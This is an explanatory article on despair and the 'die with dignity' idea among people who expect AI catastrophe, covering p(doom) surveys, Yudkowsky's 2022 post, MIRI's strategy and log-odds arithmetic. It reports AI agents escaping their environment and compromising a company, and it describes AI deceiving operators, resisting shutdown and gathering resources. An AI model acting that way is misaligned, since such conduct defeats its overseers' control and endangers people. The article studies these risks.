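# Despair and "dying with dignity" among people who expect AI catastrophe

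## Who expects AI catastrophe, and what counts as despair

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it will probably kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but permanently without power over its future. The term AI catastrophe covers both outcomes. A smaller number have said publicly that they have little or no hope of preventing it. The best-known such statement is an April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In it, he proposed that humanity aim to "die with dignity". Colleagues have argued since then about whether the facts warrant such despair and whether it does harm.

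Much of the argument has taken place within a small, closely connected set of institutions. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000, under an earlier name. For most of its history, MIRI did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend, but since 2024 it has focused mainly on warning the public and governments. In 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning and its errors, which became one of the main places where people write about AI risk outside academic journals. Effective altruism is a movement that took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and many have concluded that AI catastrophe is among the most important things to prevent. These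 groups share many members, so most respondents to a survey of "the field" may know each other.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

The argument starts with several companies' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including the design of better AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, notes that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". If each generation of AI helps to build the next, AI may pass quickly from systems that people can check to systems that they cannot.

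Superior ability is more of a concern because developers cannot reliably choose what such a system aims at. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its goals in code. The resulting system may pursue what the designers intended, the score itself, or something else that happened to go along with high scores in training. Its behavior can look the same in each case until it meets a situation where these goals call for different actions. A capable planner also has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help achieve nearly any goal.

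Alignment is the task of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend, and people in charge of it at AI companies say openly that it is unfinished. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its development work. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*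 (2026).

An AI company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin likewise thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

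Imagining the Digital Future's January 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* describes a quick route to catastrophe, in which an AI system goes rogue, and a gradual one, in which humanity loses its power. The essayist thinks that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not".

Critics dispute every step. Many researchers reject the idea of a runaway "intelligence explosion". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, because they would first need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. This finding is about the systems of early 2026, so it only partly answers pessimists, who mostly worry about later ones.

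People who accept the whole outline can also estimate very different chances of catastrophe without thinking each other's reasoning absurd. Suppose catastrophe requires that someone builds superintelligence, that alignment fails, and that nobody stops the project in time. A person who gives each step a 90% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at about 73%, while a person who gives each step 50% arrives at 12.5%.

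### How far the estimates vary

People in the field use "p(doom)" for one person's probability that AI catastrophe will happen. The number means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome and the time span, and speakers often leave out one or both. The estimates below became prominent in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic brought the subject to a mass audience. Axios reported the first four, and the last two appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

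| Person | Estimate | Outcome counted | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none given |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | not specified | none given |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
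| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The figures in the table are not comparable enough to rank. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people survive. Williams's 70% is conditional, so someone who held the same view but thought a slowdown likely could give a low overall figure. The numbers are also probably less precise than they look. Axios quotes the complaint that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling", and inside a lab 10% can mean "nobody knows, and it could be very bad".

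Surveys give a better idea of who is typical. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey with a question on extinction, polling researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates the answers of the 1,321 researchers who gave a probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models, whose answers clustered around 10% and varied a fifth as much as the researchers' answers.

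These figures also have problems. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them start from the existential-risk perspective and so promote the idea they are supposed to measure. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also criticise questions that ask for probabilities. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their top worry. That is compatible with a median of 5%, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about present harms.

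The definition of catastrophe also makes a large difference. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's views in mid-2026 on a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This definition includes events short of extinction but excludes disempowerment without mass death. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

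People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

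Selection explains part of the gap between 25% and 5%. People rarely become leaders in preventing extinction unless they already think extinction is a serious possibility, and the summit's hosts, the Centre for Effective Altruism, invited people they already regarded as leaders. One critic guessed that the circles invited account for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Before answering, some attendees had also read memos that the organisers had highlighted, though many probably had not.

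The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war, so 25% overstates what some respondents expect from AI. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not include a future in which AI systems run everything but considered human preferences still shape it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10%, assigned most of the risk to disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not be bad.

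Pessimism varies within the field. A MIRI employee ran an earlier poll of 44 people, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, and a commenter on the results noticed that MIRI staff had given much higher estimates than everyone else. MIRI's staff may have thought longest about the problem and seen how hard it is, or an organisation built around a bleak thesis may attract and keep people who believe it. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and a survey cannot separate them.

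Opinion about policy has moved further than these numbers might suggest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But people can want a slowdown without having a high p(doom). For many, a 5% chance of losing everything would be reason enough, and so would worries unrelated to extinction.

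So most people in the field are far less pessimistic than those who despair, and so are most people who work on existential risk professionally. The median view at the summit was that humanity is three times as likely to survive the century as not. A person who considers catastrophe nearly certain is outside the middle 90% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey and among the most pessimistic of the summit group. Being in a small minority doesn't make such a person wrong, but their despair doesn't represent the view of the field as a whole.

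### Five states that are easy to confuse

Someone's p(doom) is a belief, and we can infer little from it about how they feel. Pessimism here also means only the belief that a bad outcome is likely, whatever one feels or does about it. The essayist published by Imagining the Digital Future is a pessimist in this sense. After calling a bad outcome "more likely than not", the essayist immediately demands an international ban on building more powerful AI, which someone who had stopped trying would be unlikely to do.

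Fear is an emotion about a danger that may still pass, and it makes sense only while there is something left to protect. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September 2026 debate, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear" when Coxon hears them talk. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which is one person's report of what others feel.

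Despair is the emotional state of believing that something deeply valued is lost or out of reach. A researcher who grieves as she watches her four-year-old daughter play, because she is sure the girl will not live to be twenty, is in despair, even if she works a full day on alignment the next day. Giving up may or may not accompany despair.

Depression is an illness that clinicians diagnose from weeks of low mood or lost interest in almost everything, together with changes such as those in sleep, appetite and concentration. A programmer who has taken no pleasure in food, friends or music for two months, and who would feel no better if he heard that the risk from AI had vanished, is probably depressed, even if AI is all he talks about. Burnout is exhaustion and loss of motivation caused by work. A policy analyst might put her p(doom) at 3% and feel quite hopeful about the future, yet be unable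 to open her inbox after two years of seventy-hour weeks.

In practice, one person can be in several of the five states at once, and beliefs and mood can affect each other. Years of believing in a 90% chance of extinction may help bring on depression, and depression may push someone's estimate up to 90%. Hopelessness may also give an exhausted person a respectable reason to stop. For an outsider, then, a very high p(doom) is weak evidence that someone is in despair, and signs of despair do little to show that their estimate is wrong.

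When people do despair, three questions arise. The first is whether the despair is fitting. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when a dog really is dangerous. A fitting emotion can still do the person who feels it no good. The second question is whether despair reduces the effort that might still help, or whether people can work steadily without expecting to win. The third is how despair affects judgment, especially a person's ability to notice remaining chances and reject desperate plans.

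## What the 2022 "Death With Dignity" post said

Yudkowsky spends only the opening of the April 2022 post on why he thinks humanity will probably lose. The rest is a long series of imagined questions and answers that advises people who believe this on how to plan, behave and talk to others. He proposes nearly the opposite of giving up, but the bleak tone makes that easy to miss, and some readers took the title as a proposal to stop trying.

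### Where the phrase came from

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions online from anonymous participants about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. MIRI published an edited transcript that November. One participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could give them orders. He replied that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle" and prepare for it, and that preparing probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline".

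The mainline is the course of events Yudkowsky thinks most likely. He used "miracle" to mean that part of his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. People can't plan for a specific miracle because they don't know what it will be, but they can build things that would be useful in many of the worlds where one happens.

His example was the ability to run large machine-learning projects with trusted staff and without publishing the results. If someone discovered a workable approach to alignment, putting it into practice would still take a lot of work, and rivals who had read each published step could build an unaligned AGI in the meantime. So almost any world in which alignment was solvable would probably need such a closed project. Yudkowsky wanted to create one right away, though he wasn't sure how.

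Over the next few months he also used "dignity" to grade failures. A compilation of these passages, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, includes one about developers whose AI is visibly plotting against them. He thought they would probably smile at each other and find a reason to continue. In his view, they would die with more dignity if they had tools for reading the AI's thoughts and could watch it work out how to manipulate them.

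Other grades of dignity depend on how developers test the AI. Developers can hold back some situations from training and use them later to check whether the AI still behaves badly. Training on those situations too spoils the check. Going ahead after the check shows bad behavior is less dignified, and never having thought of a check is less dignified still.

Everyone dies in all these cases, but some developers come closer to surviving. A team with a sound test and a clear view of the AI's thinking might need only one thing to go unexpectedly well, while a team that never thought of testing would need several. The grading connects to the earlier advice about miracles because people who fail with more dignity would have needed less luck to survive.

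### Why Yudkowsky proposed a new goal

The 2022 post opens with a forecast that humanity will not solve alignment, "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky writes that MIRI hasn't solved it and at least knows that it hasn't. He thinks Paul Christiano's proposals are too complicated to work before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroys the world. Chris Olah studies what neural networks are computing internally. Yudkowsky expects that, at the current rate of progress, this work will at best let someone at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators.

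He then imagines the company's managers asking how they should respond to the warning. The person who raised the alarm has no answer, because detecting a plan to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a system without one. The managers aren't certain the danger is real, other companies are close behind, and if the gloomy people are right, nobody can do anything about it anyway. So they carry on, and the warning signal soon disappears.

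The story is a plausible account of how a warning could fail, because nobody in it is malicious and the managers' reasoning is fairly ordinary. But it is only a story, and the post contains little argument that alignment is as hard as the forecast requires. Yudkowsky gave his technical reasons two months later in a separate post, "AGI Ruin".

He doesn't think better cooperation alone would change the outcome. He writes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

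A person who accepts all this has a problem with motivation, because doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%", with both figures rounded. Suppose ten years of excellent work raise the true chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The world still ends in 998 cases out of 1,000. If only survival would make the work feel worthwhile, the people who did it can expect to feel that they wasted ten years.

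Yudkowsky therefore suggests a different goal, "especially on an emotional level". The goal is to help humanity die with dignity or, since he considers even that out of reach, with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. He measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, a scale on which doubling a very small chance counts as a full unit of progress, so whatever adds dignity also makes survival more likely. The new goal changes what a person treats as success. No research group can bring about survival alone, but one group can make a small improvement and know that it has done so.

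Yudkowsky applies this to Olah and to MIRI. He thinks that without Olah, probably nobody would try to read an advanced AI's intentions from its internal workings. To him, trying and failing because the newest system stores its numbers in a slightly different format is more dignified than not trying. He is sad that Earth will probably fail but not that MIRI tried, because otherwise people would have faced the end wondering whether one serious effort would have been enough.

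The MIRI example doesn't quite fit the definition. Knowing at the end that the problem really was hard may be a comfort, but it doesn't raise anyone's odds of survival. Yudkowsky is relying here on the ordinary meaning of dignity, conduct that deserves respect, and he writes elsewhere in the post about what would look better on humanity's tombstone. The same actions usually count as dignified under both meanings, but when they don't, the word's emotional appeal comes from the ordinary one.

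About halfway through his opening argument, Yudkowsky admits to a hidden hope that humanity might survive if it gets into a position to die with enough dignity and he is wrong about something fundamental. He immediately takes most of this back, arguing that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, their first rocket is more likely to explode earlier than they feared than to reach its target on half the expected fuel. He tells readers not to set their hearts on survival, and to put their emotions into something they can achieve.

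The first imagined question is whether "dying with dignity" means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous", Yudkowsky answers, because that wouldn't improve the odds of survival. He also refuses to pretend he doesn't regret his planet's death.

Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, and burned himself out to some degree. He calls this a deliberate choice that he doesn't regret, and says he is now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. The post is the best-known statement of despair about AI, and in it he reports extreme pessimism and grief, but he still thinks fighting marginally longer is worth doing.

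### Planning on an improbable assumption

The next questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether they shouldn't act as if it will succeed. They concede that there are strong arguments that it can't work, but reason that if those arguments are correct, everyone is dead anyway.

This reasoning is sometimes sound. A bridge player who can make her contract only if the opponent on her left holds the king should play as though that opponent holds it, because otherwise she will lose anyway. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point. He writes that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make only one such assumption, ever.

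In practice, he thinks, people make many such assumptions and don't keep count. For example, a researcher might have a plan that can work only if AGI is at least fifteen years away, which she considers 20% likely. She decides to assume it because she thinks humanity is doomed otherwise. A year later she realizes that the plan also requires the leading companies to share their safety research, which she also considers 20% likely. Then she finds that her method, which works on small models, has only a 20% chance of working on large ones. She makes both of these assumptions for the same reason as the first, and the reasoning seems just as sound each time. If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.8%.

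The researcher may now feel more hopeful than when she started, because the plan looks good in the world she has assumed. But suppose humanity's overall chance of survival is 5%. At least 4.2 percentage points of that come from worlds where one of her assumptions is false and something else saves everyone. She has stopped preparing for those worlds and may also have stopped noticing evidence that she is in one of them.

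This is Yudkowsky's main objection. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept looking at their real situation, bad as it was, until something unexpected went right and they could use it. Favorable surprises happen, but one is unlikely to be the one a particular plan requires. The bridge player knows the rules and can list every arrangement of the cards that would let her win, but nobody can make such a list for AI. The case for planning around one condition would be much stronger if someone could show that nearly all the worlds where humanity survives share it.

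Yudkowsky also warns against overestimating a plan's chance of working. He compares alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where plans that look sound keep failing for reasons nobody foresaw. If a plan in a complicated, untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at 0%. If it seems certain to work even to him, he gives it perhaps 50%.

He offers no data for these figures, which are best read as meaning "much less than you think". They don't count against work like Olah's, which has value even without a complete victory. A failed attempt to read an AI's intentions still produces tools and knowledge that someone else can use. By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. They take money and people away from more realistic work, and their inventors tend to answer criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

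Yudkowsky argues that thinking in terms of "dignity" leads people to the right conclusion faster than a calculation does. Most people can feel that there is something undignified about pretending to be less doomed than they are, even if they couldn't explain what is wrong with the argument from expected value. He also hints that the change of goal may make people less likely to fool themselves. Someone who can't bear to work without a good chance of winning has a strong motive to believe in any plan that appears to offer one, while someone content to make a small improvement has less reason to do so. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it.

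### Desperate and unethical acts

Despair could also lead people to abandon ordinary moral limits, either because nothing seems to matter or because the stakes seem to justify anything. Yudkowsky gives this danger more space than any other. He uses lying as the test case, with the questioner asking whether people who know the truth should tell everyone that things are fine, which would prevent panic and might bring in more resources.

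Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with one another. The damage would be greatest when a real chance appeared, because people who had spent years spreading false reassurance would then need the public to believe the truth and act on it.

Yudkowsky is equally against running through the streets wailing of doom. He suggests breaking down in private or with a trusted friend instead. He argues that public panic makes people associate belief in AI catastrophe with those who can't control their emotions, which would weaken everyone's position if an unexpected hope appeared.

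The questioner keeps asking for a justification in terms of expected value, and Yudkowsky eventually tells him never to reason that way again. He explains why with the example of a bank robbery. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. If asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some of them will think without prompting about the chance of getting caught, the harm to a society where people can't trust each other, and what would happen if everyone did the same. They count all of these as consequences, so they don't rob banks.

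When judging whether to rob a bank to help the poor, other people count only the money that reaches the poor. They treat the robbery's other problems as objections to consequentialism, which they assume favors robbing banks. Yudkowsky thinks they should stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behavior. Otherwise, he thinks, they will end up like a film villain explaining a grand plan that the audience can see won't work. He calls people "genre-savvy" if they can recognize when they are making such an argument themselves.

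Yudkowsky also writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." People might reasonably debate whether to break a serious moral rule if that would save the world, but he doesn't believe any such act would. On his view, then, someone who expects to lose has less excuse for lying or stealing than someone who expects to win, because the pessimist would be giving up their ethics for nothing. He describes himself as a "relatively" safe person to be near as the world ends, though he allows that a cheerful person with no idea what was coming would be safer.

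The argument depends on the factual claim that extreme acts don't improve humanity's chances even slightly. If a theft raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would earn more than one and a half units of dignity by the post's measure, so the definition doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky rules it out because he believes such acts nearly always make things worse once other people react, and because he again relies on the ordinary meaning of "dignity", in which theft is undignified whatever it achieves.

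Yudkowsky knew that a reader could accept the forecast of doom and reject both of these reasons. When his questioner remarks that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, he answers that he failed to teach them what he knows. If he had understood this earlier, he "would have warned them not to try".

Yudkowsky published anyway because he had spent years trying not to panic people, and he didn't think that had worked any better than the other things he had tried. He also believes that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people could discuss the danger openly, even if that frightened some who overheard. He may be right that openness does more good than harm. But that doesn't protect anyone from the minority who might take a hopeless forecast as permission to act unethically, and the post's advice about ethics works only on readers willing to follow it.

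### Which parts were a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, and its last questioner asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, and describes it as a preview of what he might have to say if things ever became that desperate. The questioner is relieved, then confused about which version to believe. Yudkowsky tells him to decide by working out what is true. He adds that people who prefer to trust the "very serious people" who think AGI is thirty years away will probably be happier and less disruptive if they keep doing so.

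Many readers couldn't tell what Yudkowsky meant. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI employee who had run the earlier poll of 44 people about existential risk, answered them in a comment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, saw the comment before he posted it, and both endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that the joke was the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the final answer, which pretended that everything before it was a joke. He said the rest of the post gave Yudkowsky's honest views in his usual informal style. He added that the "0%" was not literal and that the post was not a preview of something Yudkowsky might need to say later.

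Yudkowsky intended the post's last answer to give readers who would rather not believe him an easy way out. One commenter objected that if he really thought the situation was this desperate, then by the post's own standards he was lying. The objection has some force. Regular readers could recognize the answer's purpose, but a frightened newcomer had no reliable way to do so, and Yudkowsky had just argued that paternalistic deception makes it harder to coordinate later.

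Bensinger also went through several things that the title might mean:

| Possible meaning | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thinks success very unlikely, and MIRI will act accordingly | True |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success very low, say below 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
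| MIRI has given up on reducing existential risk from AI | False |
| MIRI will stay pessimistic even if the situation starts to look better | False |

His evidence about the research team came from a poll he had run about a year earlier. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. He gave no deadline. Five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

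The five answers show that the researchers didn't all agree, since three of them left at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome, but five is far too few to show what was typical. The median was 70%, but it would have been 96% if two more researchers had replied and both had said 98%. Bensinger pointed out that the sample could be skewed in either direction. The question also covered more than AI catastrophe, because the future can fall far short of its potential without humanity going extinct or losing all control.

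He didn't think the leadership's pessimism was very new either. In 2014, before becoming executive director, Soares had put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%, according to a newspaper's paraphrase. Soares's estimate of success rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit and the quality of some important participants impressed him. It fell again as the political situation got worse and he lost confidence in those participants. Soares had revised his view in both directions, which counts against the idea that MIRI's leaders would stay pessimistic whatever happened.

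On the timing, Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to even gloomier, and had become less sure which actions would help. He thought this had led them to put more weight on honest discussion and clear thinking across the wider field.

When another commenter complained that people in the field still didn't know what to do, Bensinger made the post's advice more concrete. He wanted more people to try new approaches to alignment, especially ways of making AI systems easier to understand. He also suggested that they think in advance about which favorable surprises were plausible, what early evidence of each would look like, and how to respond if it appeared. Meanwhile, they could build teams capable of running first-class machine-learning experiments, so that they would be ready if someone found an approach worth testing.

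### MIRI after 2022

MIRI later placed its hopes in an area where Yudkowsky had seen very little hope. When a participant in the 2021 question session asked about making the public afraid of AGI research, Yudkowsky doubted that it would help. He said it might gain a few months or a couple of years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and officials might conclude that their own government had to build AGI first. He considered the problem mainly technical because he thought no plausible amount of cooperation would be enough without progress on alignment.

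By 2023 he was publicly asking governments to stop AI development. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for policies that could include a military strike on a "rogue datacenter" in certain circumstances. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, one supporter warned that arguing for treaties backed by force didn't make it "open season" for other extreme ideas, and referred readers to the Q&A in the 2022 post.

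MIRI changed direction soon afterwards. In its January 2024 strategy update, it still expected humanity to lose control of smarter-than-human AI and go extinct as a result. But it had "a glimmer of hope" because the release of ChatGPT had led many more people, including policymakers, to discuss extinction risk, and to discuss it better. MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on, with communications supporting the policy goal. It described candor as a good default, much as Yudkowsky had argued when he rejected comforting lies.

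*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said that MIRI's objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that MIRI believed nothing less would prevent catastrophe. By the end of the year, MIRI had reserves for about two more years.

The change fits the 2022 advice fairly well. Something in politics, though not in alignment research, went better than Yudkowsky's model had predicted, and MIRI reorganized to make use of it. The new strategy also relies on rival governments agreeing to stop, which is improbable. This is probably not the error the post warned against, as long as MIRI treats an agreement as unlikely and keeps looking for alternatives. MIRI has stated its one large assumption openly and given a reason for it, whereas the researcher with three 20% assumptions lost track of what she was assuming. However, an organization that spends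 years campaigning for a single outcome may find it harder to notice other solutions.

The best-known product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. According to *IABIED Book Review* (McAleese, 2026), they argue that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Unlike the flat prediction at the start of the 2022 post, this claim is conditional, so a reader can accept it and still think that humanity has a good chance if nobody builds such an AI. After the book came out, MIRI told potential donors that it intended to try projects unlike anything it had done before.

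Yudkowsky himself shows little sign of having become much more hopeful. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times, begins with the reporter recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. The opening gives no time span for the estimate. Yudkowsky published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026 and another with "Murphy's Curse" in its title the following month. He had already applied the idea of Murphy's Curse to alignment in 2022.

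Yudkowsky returned to the question of how to live with such beliefs in December 2025, when he wrote *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay on staying sane that the podcast Askwho Casts AI outlined. He again recommends being genre-savvy, tells readers not to make the end of the world about themselves, and suggests that they simply decide to be sane. He calls psychological resilience "a skill issue", though the essay's title suggests that he still doubts whether he can teach the skill.

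## Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky introduces "dignity points" partly as a joke, but he gives them an exact unit, humanity's log odds of survival. Several readers took the mathematics seriously and found that the unit works well for crediting small improvements but leads to bad choices between gambles.

### What one bit means

Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. If humanity survives with probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p. A 50% chance gives odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance gives odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

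log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A base-2 logarithm gives log odds in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. Even odds are 0 bits, and probabilities below 50% have negative log odds. A 0.1% chance is about −10 bits, because odds of 1 to 999 have to double about ten times to become even.

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
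| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% | −1.22 | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A graph of the first column against the second is the logistic success curve, an S that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One bit adds the most probability, about 17 percentage points, when the starting chance is 41%, and almost nothing when it is 0.1%. Yudkowsky puts humanity in the "basement" of this curve. One commenter disagreed and put the chance of success at about 30%, which is on the steep part.

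The post describes doubling humanity's chance of survival, which differs from doubling its odds. The difference is negligible when the chance is close to zero but huge when it is around 50%. Doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain, and certainty is infinitely many bits away.

The scale also shows how vague the post's "0%" is. One reader had no idea whether it meant 0.1% or something many thousands of times smaller. Bensinger told another that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. He thought one in 100,000 was much lower than his own estimate, but he could imagine Yudkowsky believing it. All these figures round to 0%, but one in a billion is about 20 bits below one in a thousand, which is about as pessimistic as most people get. Closing that gap would take about twice as much good work as going from one in a thousand to even odds.

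### Why someone might count this way

Suppose humanity's chance of survival starts at 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The chance is 3.1% after five projects and 50.6% after all ten. Measured in percentage points, the first project contributed 0.1 and the last nearly 17, even though both doubled the odds. The last project gets more credit only because the other nine had already finished, and if the projects had happened in reverse order, the first and last would have swapped credit. Counting in bits gives each project the same credit, which seems fair.

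This gives a pessimist a decent reason to feel that early work is worthwhile, without any false beliefs about the result. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short explainer, compares changing the goal with the obvious alternative of persuading oneself that the odds are better than they are. People who do that start making poor predictions about AI, and then silly decisions. Aiming at dignity instead of survival also distorts decisions, according to the explainer, but less.

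Paul Christiano, who disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, liked the unit for another reason. He thought it would help people with very different estimates discuss whether a piece of research was any good. For example, after a breakthrough that made several hard theoretical problems look more tractable, one person might lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. The first person gains about 1.2 bits and the second about 1.0, even though the first has halved the risk and the second has hardly changed it. They roughly agree about the value of the research but disagree about how much more humanity needs.

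Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives everyone log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials will then expect to need another 6.6 bits, while someone who thinks it has ten will expect to need another 29.9.

Real research may not divide up so neatly. One comment gave a condition under which it would. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold, and uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one). Then each unit of improvement adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is. With a normal distribution, the number of bits depends on the starting probability of success. An improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation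 adds about 0.23 bits at 50% and about 0.47 bits at 0.13%. So optimists and pessimists could agree about what a project achieved and still disagree, by a factor of two, about how many bits it added.

### The incoherence objection

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, read the post as telling people to maximize the log odds of survival. If each option has a single known chance of survival, this is the same as maximizing that chance, because log odds rise whenever the chance does. But the two goals can favor different options when an option is a gamble and someone averages the log odds over its possible results.

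One commenter called the resulting goal incoherent by the standards of expected utility theory. In that theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a person gives each outcome a value and ranks gambles by their average value. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, and survival is better, the person should always pick the option with the higher overall chance of survival, whether that chance comes from one lottery or several in a row.

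The commenter's example has two options. The safe one gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. The other depends on a coin toss, with a 1% chance after heads and a 0.1% chance after tails. The coin toss is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. In 100,000 worlds like this one, it would save 550, while the safe option would save 500.

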